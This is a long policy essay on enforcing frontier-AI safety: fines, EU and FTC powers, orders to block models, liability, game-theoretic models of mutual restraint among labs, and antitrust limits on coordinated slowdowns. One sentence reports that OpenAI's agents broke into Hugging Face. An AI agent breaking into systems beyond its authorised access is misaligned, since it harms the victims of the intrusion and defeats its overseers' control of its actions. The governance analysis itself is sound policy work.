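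The argument for starting with persuasion is that the regulator can't tell at first which companies want to comply and which will exploit any leniency. Companies that want to comply will resent being treated as crooks, so the regulator tries persuasion first and learns from how each company responds. Persuasion works on the cynical companies only because they know that severe penalties can follow.

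Some evidence supports starting gently. Toni Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) studied 129 Australian nursing homes. Compliance had improved two years later in homes whose inspectors disapproved firmly of violations but treated managers with respect. It fell where inspectors were either harsh and stigmatising or tolerant. But the study did not assign inspectors at random, Braithwaite was testing his own theory, and a nursing home has much less money for lawyers than an AI company. The Gujarat experiment gives some support for the severe penalties at the top of the pyramid, since factories cut pollution mainly where they risked closure or losing their electricity.

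Critics have found several weaknesses in this strategy. In *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), about Australia's competition regulator, Christine Parker argued that an agency which treats violations as moral wrongs without political support for that view can provoke a business backlash that weakens the agency. Timing is a bigger worry for AI, because the strategy assumes that the regulator deals with the same company repeatedly. Alder could release several models while the regulator moved from a letter to a fine, and its first serious violation could be catastrophic. A regulator of frontier AI therefore needs a way to start with sanctions near the top of its range in an emergency.

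The harshest penalty also has to be usable. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that an agency whose only real power is to revoke licences will find it politically impossible to do so except against extraordinary offenders, and companies will know it. Something similar happened in accounting. The criminal conviction of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002 finished off a firm with tens of thousands of employees, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. By then prosecutors were dealing with KPMG, one of the few remaining giant accounting firms, over illegal tax shelters, and they settled without putting the firm on trial.

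Frontier AI also has only a handful of leading developers, and hospitals and government departments may depend on their models. If the regulator's only option is to switch off Alder's model for everyone, it probably won't do it. It needs less drastic orders, such as a halt to new customers, a block on biology questions, or a return to Alder's previous model. A return to the previous model is especially useful because customers keep a working product, which makes the threat believable.

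### The fines now available

| Law | Maximum fine | Who imposes or seeks it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state Attorney General, in court |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The state Attorney General |
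| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU Court of Justice |

California can fine developers for failing to publish required documents, report incidents or follow their own frameworks, and for certain false statements, according to the statute in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). Legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York cut its maximums by the same proportion, from $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier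 AI*.

These fines are far too small to deter a company that considers only money. If a company has a one-in-four chance of paying, a $1 million fine offsets a gain of $250,000. To reach $800 million in fines, California's Attorney General would have to prove 800 separate violations. At most, the state laws work by embarrassing companies and by giving safety staff a legal duty to cite when they argue with their managers.

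The flat cap can even encourage companies to hide incidents. Suppose a breach of Alder's framework caused an incident. If Alder reports the incident, it exposes itself to a $1 million fine for the breach. If it stays silent, it risks $2 million in fines for the breach and the silence, but with a one-in-four chance of having to pay, its expected cost is only $500,000. The penalty for concealment should therefore be several times the penalty for a self-reported breach.

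The EU's limit, set out in the European Commission's *Article 101*, is much larger because it grows with the company. At 3% of turnover, it reaches $800 million for a company with a turnover of about $27 billion. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that it would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, which owns Google. Anthropic also wants penalties to rise with global revenue and with repeated violations. But penalties based on revenue suit start-ups badly, because a company with a very capable model and almost no sales has a great deal to gain from an early release, and in Europe its fine could not exceed €15 million.

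### What the EU's AI Office can do, and has done

In frontier AI, the AI Office's powers come closest to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. The Office can demand documents and evaluate models, itself or through appointed experts. At a higher level, it can request measures, which under the European Commission's *Article 93* range from complying with the act to withdrawing or recalling the model. Before requesting measures, the Office can hold a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can then make the company's promises binding.

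The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure and makes these powers quite strong. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand all the access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, so that Alder couldn't study the tests and train its next filter to pass them. METR had to negotiate for much of the access that the Commission can order.

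So far the Commission has publicly used only the lowest step. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach had been very cooperative before August. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including what they had changed in response (Uuk, 2026,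 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from several civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further, up to fines and removal from the market.

Four months is too short to judge, and responsive regulation recommends starting with questions. The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms, suggests that it will open cases fairly quickly and finish them slowly. It opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later. Christoph also notes that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small, and he cites a report recommending at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. If a case takes two years, the model will be long obsolete by the time it ends, so the fine may deter but can't protect anyone from that model.

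### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, so the first federal enforcement has come from the FTC. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had accused nobody of breaking the law, and the investigation also covered METR (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*).

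The FTC can make companies hand over evidence that a voluntary evaluator couldn't. Anthropic told investors that an investigation itself could be expensive and lead to changes in how its models are designed. Including METR in an investigation is more awkward because, although an investigator may need what METR knows, Anthropic's staff will be more careful around an evaluator whose notes could end up in a government case.

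The FTC's power covers deception and unfair injury to consumers, not catastrophic risk as such. If Alder publishes a weak framework and follows it, it deceives nobody. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests cause harm by hacking, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Such liability would reach further, but so far it is only a suggestion.

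The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of its basic law. It usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and seeks fines if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. A 20-year order requiring outside assessments of Alder would be valuable, and the threat of fines in the billions would make it credible, but Alder would generally have to break the law and then the order before the FTC could fine it.

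State attorneys general can use consumer law too. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October, as noted in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Their complaint is about ChatGPT's effects on minors, so it will probably settle little about catastrophic risk.

### Losing government contracts

A government can also refuse to buy or use a model. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies ban from government devices any frontier system that lacks a recognised safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on such systems for sensitive work. These measures are quick, need no trial, and work on foreign companies that American courts cannot easily reach.

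A condition on government purchases matters only to companies that want government business. OpenAI's version requires an evaluation but not a good result, so a company could do badly and still sell to the government. A ban on buying systems with unresolved serious findings would be stronger. It would also give officials a way to punish a company they dislike, so the findings should come from someone other than the buyer.

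### A power to block or withdraw a model

Someone has to be able to stop the release of a model that could help to kill thousands of people. The two leading companies' proposals differ most sharply on whether the government should have this power. In June 2026 Anthropic published a plan that offers governments several ways to block a model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the idea to the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground unsafe aircraft. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The company would make the final decision and would have to publish the findings and its response.

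American states have moved away from requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a full shutdown capability. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, no newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this duty. Without a dedicated law, the federal government used export controls in June 2026 to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The pending FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders.

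Any power to stop a model needs a trigger, a standard of proof, a time limit and an appeal. The EU's rules and Anthropic's proposal differ on these points.

| | EU rules | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An infringement, or a serious systemic risk | Missing reports or evaluations; an unsuitable evaluator; too little time or access; a finding of significant catastrophic risk |
| Proof | For urgent orders, a finding of infringement on first appearance | As one option, the agency must persuade a court |
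| Time limit | The article on urgent orders sets none | Emergency orders lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them |
| Appeal | To the EU courts | Fast judicial review |

Most of the triggers Anthropic proposes for stopping a model are facts that a judge can check, such as whether the evaluator had access to the model. The last is a judgement about risk, and under one of Anthropic's suggested safeguards the agency could act on it only if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluator had found the risk. This protects companies from an official with a grudge. But if Alder's evaluator is lenient and government testers get past the filter in an afternoon, the agency couldn't act on that result. It would be better to let the agency also act on a failed government re-check, provided it publishes the test's pass mark in advance.

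**Proof.** The standard should depend on how much the order costs. Suppose holding back Alder's model for three months costs Alder and its customers $200 million, and the feared disaster would cost $1 billion, the lowest amount in the Illinois definition. If the order would prevent the disaster, it is worth making when the chance of the disaster exceeds

$200 million ÷ $1 billion = 20 percent

A year's withdrawal costing $800 million would be justified only if the chance of a $1 billion disaster were above 80 percent. So a regulator should be able to get a short order on fairly weak evidence, but should need much better evidence to extend it. For a disaster costing $100 billion, a 0.2 percent chance would justify the three-month order, but hardly any court would recognise that as proof. Legislators who are worried about the largest disasters should therefore write the standard as a level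 of risk. A court would then decide whether the evidence supported a 0.2 percent chance, which is easier than deciding whether the disaster was likely.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans differ on what happens if CAISI misses its deadline for evaluating a model. Under OpenAI's, the company may release the model without penalty. Under Anthropic's, a missing evaluation is itself grounds for blocking the release, so the company bears the consequences of delay. OpenAI's approach protects companies from an agency that never finishes, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an annotated critique of OpenAI's plan, objects that it would make the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity. With CAISI's present budget of about $10 million, companies could probably avoid testing by releasing models faster than it can evaluate them. A fair compromise would allow one short extension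 when the agency can name the test it still has to run, and would fund the agency through fees so that it can finish on time.

Alder should be able to challenge an order before a judge within days, with an independent technical adviser to help the judge. The order should stay in force during the appeal, since Alder could otherwise release the model just by appealing. EU law already generally requires a company that challenges a Commission decision to obey it in the meantime, unless the court orders otherwise. Under the Commission's procedure, Alder would have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission could fine it.

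Even a well-designed power to stop a model has two gaps. An order that keeps a model off the market doesn't stop Alder's own staff from using it for dangerous research. And nobody can recall a model once anyone can download its weights, so the regulator has to act before an open-weight model is released.

### Liability instead of audits

Some people would rather rely on liability lawsuits, which make a developer pay for the harm its model causes but let it decide which precautions are worth taking. The developer usually knows more about its models than any auditor, and liability rewards it for using that knowledge to reduce risks that nobody has written a test for. An audited company has an incentive to pass the audit, which may not be the same as being safe. Liability also has no pass mark for the industry to lobby over.

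Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the classic comparison of the two approaches. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, and it costs less to administer because the legal process starts only after someone is hurt. Regulation has the advantage when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when the company could escape a lawsuit. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Alder could escape a lawsuit over an engineered virus, for example, because a victim would struggle to prove that its model had helped, and Alder would blame the terrorist.

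In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes a way to penalize companies for risking disasters too large for them to pay for. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases, in proportion to the much larger disaster the company had risked. If Alder's model helped in an attack that hurt ten people but could easily have killed thousands, Alder would pay for some of the risk to the thousands. This depends on a small disaster happening before the large one. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so legislators would have to make more than a minor change to the law.

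Using both audits and liability is better than relying on either alone. Audits can find a skipped test before anyone is hurt, and liability gives Alder a reason to fix weaknesses its auditor never thought to look for. Audits also create the logs that a victim would need in a lawsuit. The law could require developers to carry insurance as well, which would help victims of medium-sized accidents and give insurers a reason to question developers closely, though no insurer could cover a trillion-dollar disaster.

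This combination fails if passing an audit brings immunity from lawsuits, as Ball and California's SB 813 proposed. Once certified, Alder would have little financial reason to fix a flaw that its certifier had missed. Anthropic argues that complying with a federal regime should give a company neither immunity nor a presumption in its favour under state law. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for partial ones, and Khan notes that the blueprint leaves the whole liability standard for others to work out.

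Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their new AI laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's law has no such bar, and it lets certain employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. Victims could presumably still bring ordinary negligence claims in all three states and cite any breach of the company's own published framework as evidence of carelessness. The risk of such claims gives companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague. A legislature could reduce the problem by setting minimum requirements for what frameworks contain and telling courts to treat a missing or evasive commitment as evidence against the developer too.

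## Keeping restraint mutual among companies

Alder might hold back its model without the threat of a fine if it expected Birch to do the same, and to stop if Alder cheated. Game theorists study such arrangements with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also described AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

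### The repeated game

Suppose that in every round, say a month, two companies, Alder and Birch, each choose to hold back or to race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff *R* of 3. If both race, each gets *P* = 1, because neither gains on the other and both run more risk. If Alder races alone, it gets *T* = 5 and Birch gets 0. In a single round, Alder gets more by racing whatever Birch does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Birch holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if Birch races. Birch faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back.

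Repetition can change this because Birch can respond. Suppose each company holds back until it notices the other racing, and then races for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. If both hold back for ever, Alder's total is

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ)

If Alder cheats and Birch notices after *k* rounds, Alder gets *T* for *k* rounds and *P* in every round after that, for a total of

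*T*(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏ*P* / (1 − δ)

Alder does at least as well by holding back when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. A δ of 0.5 is enough if Birch notices after one round, but δ has to be about 0.84 if it takes four. An evaluator who cuts the delay from four months to one can therefore make a deal possible between companies that would otherwise be too impatient to keep it.

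Ordinary commercial impatience is only a small obstacle. A company that discounts future profits by 10 percent a year has a monthly δ of about 0.99, which would be enough even if cheating went unnoticed for a year. But δ also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If Alder's managers think there is a one in five chance each month that the race will end, their δ is at most 0.8, and they won't keep a deal that takes four months to police.

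Restraint collapses if a company expects its head start to win the race outright. Say there is a chance *q* that by the time Birch notices, Alder is so far ahead that Birch's response no longer matters, and Alder goes on collecting *T*. The condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / ((1 − *q*)(*T* − *P*))

| Rounds before Birch notices | Lowest δ, no chance of a decisive win | Lowest δ, one-in-four chance | Lowest δ, even chance |
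|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No δ below 1 is enough |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 | No δ below 1 is enough |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 | No δ below 1 is enough |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.97 | No δ below 1 is enough |

The real situation is probably worse than the table shows, because a longer delay also makes a decisive win more likely, and the winner might get far more than 5. People who want the companies to cooperate worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, because it could turn a lead of a few weeks into one that nobody can close. A deal is easier to make while no company expects to win outright. Once a company does, its rivals can't punish it for cheating, and only a government that can take the prize away has leverage.

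Outside penalties also help in the milder case. At δ = 0.8 and a delay of four rounds, Alder would earn a total of about 16.8 by cheating and 15 by holding back. A fine of about 4.4, payable when Birch notices, would make cheating unprofitable. That is a little more than two rounds of the extra profit from racing alone.

The payoffs are also in dispute. If Birch's managers think racing is fairly safe, their *P* might be 2.5, and the δ they need rises to 0.8 with a one-round delay and to 0.95 with a four-round delay. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to the calls for a slowdown by arguing that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product. On that view there is hardly a dilemma. Evidence that changed his mind about the danger might do more for mutual restraint than better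 monitoring.

### Responding to a breach

Racing forever after one suspected violation is a very harsh response, and it works badly when companies make mistakes about each other. If Alder has a 2 percent chance in each round of wrongly concluding that Birch has cheated, the chance that the deal survives 20 rounds is 0.98²⁰, or about two thirds, even if nobody cheats. Such mistakes seem likely in AI, because a surprisingly good model could come from a secret training run or a clever idea.

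Robert Axelrod invited specialists to submit computer programs that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) he reported that the simplest entry, tit for tat, won both of his tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so it punishes cheating at once and forgives as soon as the other player cooperates again. But a single misunderstanding between two tit-for-tat players can set off a long series of alternating retaliations, and later work by Axelrod and others found that it helps to let some offences go.

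Robert Keohane's *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986) distinguishes specific from diffuse reciprocity. Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of roughly equal value in a set order. Under diffuse reciprocity, members of a group follow shared standards without keeping strict accounts, and expect the others to do the same. Specific reciprocity can turn into a feud when partners disagree about who owes what, while diffuse reciprocity is vulnerable to free riders. Rivals with little reason to trust each other should probably start with specific exchanges of things an outsider can count, such as weeks of delay or the number of evaluators on site. Sharing safety research freely is closer to diffuse reciprocity, and can start immediately because a free rider who uses the research does little harm.

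Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves, in some cases for centuries. In the ones that lasted, users monitored each other or hired monitors who answered to them, and penalties usually started small and rose with repeated offences. Ostrom argued that many people will follow a rule as long as they believe most others do, so a small penalty is useful mainly because it shows everyone that somebody is watching. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for the principles she drew from these cases.

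A farmer in Ostrom's studies who steals a turn of water doesn't ruin the valley, but some breaches by AI companies could be catastrophic. Small first penalties therefore make sense only for breaches that everyone can survive. Racing ahead in response to a breach is also a bad penalty, since it puts the public at risk as well as the cheater. If a company's test logs arrived late, the evaluator could warn it privately, and then publicly if it happened again. If a company released a model early, a rival could have the right to release its own model the same number of weeks early, and no more. A secret training run on a forbidden scale should be reported straight to a regulator with the power to stop it.

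### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety frameworks include conditions about rivals, mostly ones that let the company do less. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the clause may change. Google DeepMind likewise warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether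 other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 went further. The policy no longer requires a pause if Anthropic believes that it does not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained in an interview, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

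The clauses have much the same effect. Suppose Alder's framework has a clause like OpenAI's, and Birch starts selling a model whose filter lets through 40 attempts in 1,000. Alder could loosen its own filter to let through 39 instead of five and still be more protective than Birch. It could argue, fairly plausibly, that this adds little risk because anyone it refuses can go to Birch. The least careful company then sets the standard for every company with such a clause.

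The clauses also lack the features that made tit for tat successful. Alder judges Birch's safeguards from the outside, with poor evidence, and has an interest in judging them inadequate. None of OpenAI's four conditions requires it to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves. A better clause would let an evaluator with access to Birch decide whether Birch had lapsed, limit how far Alder could loosen its filter, and require Alder to go back to five within, say, 30 days of Birch fixing the problem.

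Companies have also said they would do more under certain conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that if others at or near the frontier verifiably stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is weaker than a promise, but rivals can learn from it what they would get in return. In an older example, OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or what counts as close, so a rival could hardly rely on it.

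The usefulness of any such promise depends on the company's record of keeping promises. In thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment mainly as a matter of trust. A rival that saw Anthropic withdraw one promise will want the next one in a form that Anthropic can't withdraw on its own.

### From the July letter to the November speed limits

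The public effort to make restraint mutual began in earnest on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. It did not ask any company to slow down, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

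The wording was vague enough for all of them to sign. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to make it testable. It proposed naming the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, either making AI research safer or serving customers with existing models. One of IFP's criteria for a good policy is that it doesn't systematically disadvantage cautious companies, and the clauses in company frameworks fail to meet it.

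In early September the lead sponsors of the three state AI laws also urged the companies to work together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and in the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Admitting evaluators was a good opening move in the repeated game, because Anthropic would lose relatively little if nobody copied it, and evaluators inside every company would reveal cheating sooner. Altman and Elon Musk joined the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, and OpenAI matched the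 promise on evaluators.

No company had yet promised to slow down. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that none had named a model it would delay, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new frontier models that same month.

Delays followed, but each company decided on its own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents as part of pacing its releases. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called this delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also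 paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The companies gave something up by delaying, which is better evidence of sincerity than any essay. But in the game, a company that holds back regardless of what its rivals do gives them no reason to copy it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, complains that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

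The two companies' November proposals would limit different things.

| | Anthropic's speed limit | OpenAI's capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How soon a new model can help to build its successor | How capable models may become before safeguards catch up |
| Rule | A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend | Developers must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold |
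| What the company does already | Keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except safety research | Publishes its models' perplexity over time |
| What an outsider would need to see | Logs of which models the company's researchers use | Scores on the same test for every company |

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anyone with access to the usage logs could check Anthropic's rule fairly easily. The exception for safety research is a weak point, because research that makes models more obedient often makes them more useful too, and an evaluator would have to decide which projects qualify.

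Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with a lower score meaning better prediction. OpenAI calls it the closest thing to a model's IQ. If companies shared their scores, it would help rivals notice a sudden jump in capability without access to each other's offices. But the scores are comparable only if every company tests on the same text and none has trained on it. Much of the recent progress in AI has also come from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests, and companies would have to rely heavily on those tests to detect such gains.

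Neither proposal would pause AI development. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would not, better verification can get Anthropic to accept a limit on the pace of development but not a halt. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. Anthropic's next step is a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

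### Competition law

Economists use the same repeated game to explain how cartels hold together, so competition law is a problem for a slowdown. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits against harms. They treat a few types as illegal "per se", whatever the justification, including standard cases of competitors agreeing to limit output. A pact between AI companies to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

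Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. But Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so favour competition.

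Felstead applies antitrust law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, the other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a formal agreement might be illegal per se. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with a common auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, which would be easier to defend than a formal agreement. Felstead's main point is that the features that make a pause work, such as commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defecting, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

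A company can generally match a rival's restraint legally if the two have no agreement, so OpenAI could copy a delay in Anthropic's training. The legality of public offers of mutual restraint is less certain. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, after its chief executive used a call with investors to tell its main rival how they could end a price war. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others did has a similar form, though it concerns danger rather than prices.

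The officials who enforce antitrust law see little need for an exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet with companies. Such cooperation could include sharing a newly discovered way to trick a model, which resembles the sharing of cyber threats that the two agencies approved in a 2014 policy statement. It could also include agreeing on release dates or training budgets, which is unlike sharing cyber threats.

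This may explain why the companies seem to have given different answers. In September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Those talks appeared to be about safety cooperation, not a joint slowdown. By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

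Even friendly officials could not protect the companies from every lawsuit over coordination, because private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. The state legislators who in September urged the companies to coordinate can't promise that their own attorneys general won't sue over the result.

### An exemption or a government forum

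| Route | What it would protect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| New guidance from the Justice Department and FTC | Joint testing and sharing information about threats | Does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs |
| A business review letter from the Justice Department | One plan that the companies describe in advance | Gives only the department's own view |
| The Banks–Schiff carve-out, reportedly now part of the annual defence bill | Sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and theft of data by Chinese companies | Leaves out agreements about pace |
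| Amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Limits on output, if tied to a safety risk | Companies would still have to win under the rule of reason |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Agreements that the government sponsors and supervises | The president must find a threat to national defence |
| A statutory duty to slow down | Whatever the statute requires | Congress has to pass it |

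Felstead proposed amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which gives joint research projects milder antitrust treatment but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing a risk, through a transparent and reviewable process with a time limit.

The Defense Production Act provides a model for a government forum. Section 708 lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors and gives those who follow it a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General has to approve the agreement, government officials supervise the meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using Section 708 for a slowdown would be bold, and a court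 might doubt that holding back a technology counts as preparing for national defence.

A statutory duty is the cleanest solution, because complying with the law is not a conspiracy. It would also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary deal. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei preferring regulation for that reason. Companies can lobby for such a law together, since the Supreme Court has long held that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid joint petitions to government. The July letter was therefore one of the legally safer steps the companies' staff could have taken.

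Whichever route Congress chose, Alder and Birch should not have to tell each other their plans. Each would report its training runs and release dates to an agency, which would set the pace after hearing from both. The agency would announce breaches quickly and publish the rules and the reasons for them. Any company above the threshold could take part on equal terms.

The rules should also set a minimum for safety, never a maximum. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, although they had the technology to do so. AI companies that share a standard for filters could easily reach a similar understanding not to exceed it.

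### The cartel objection

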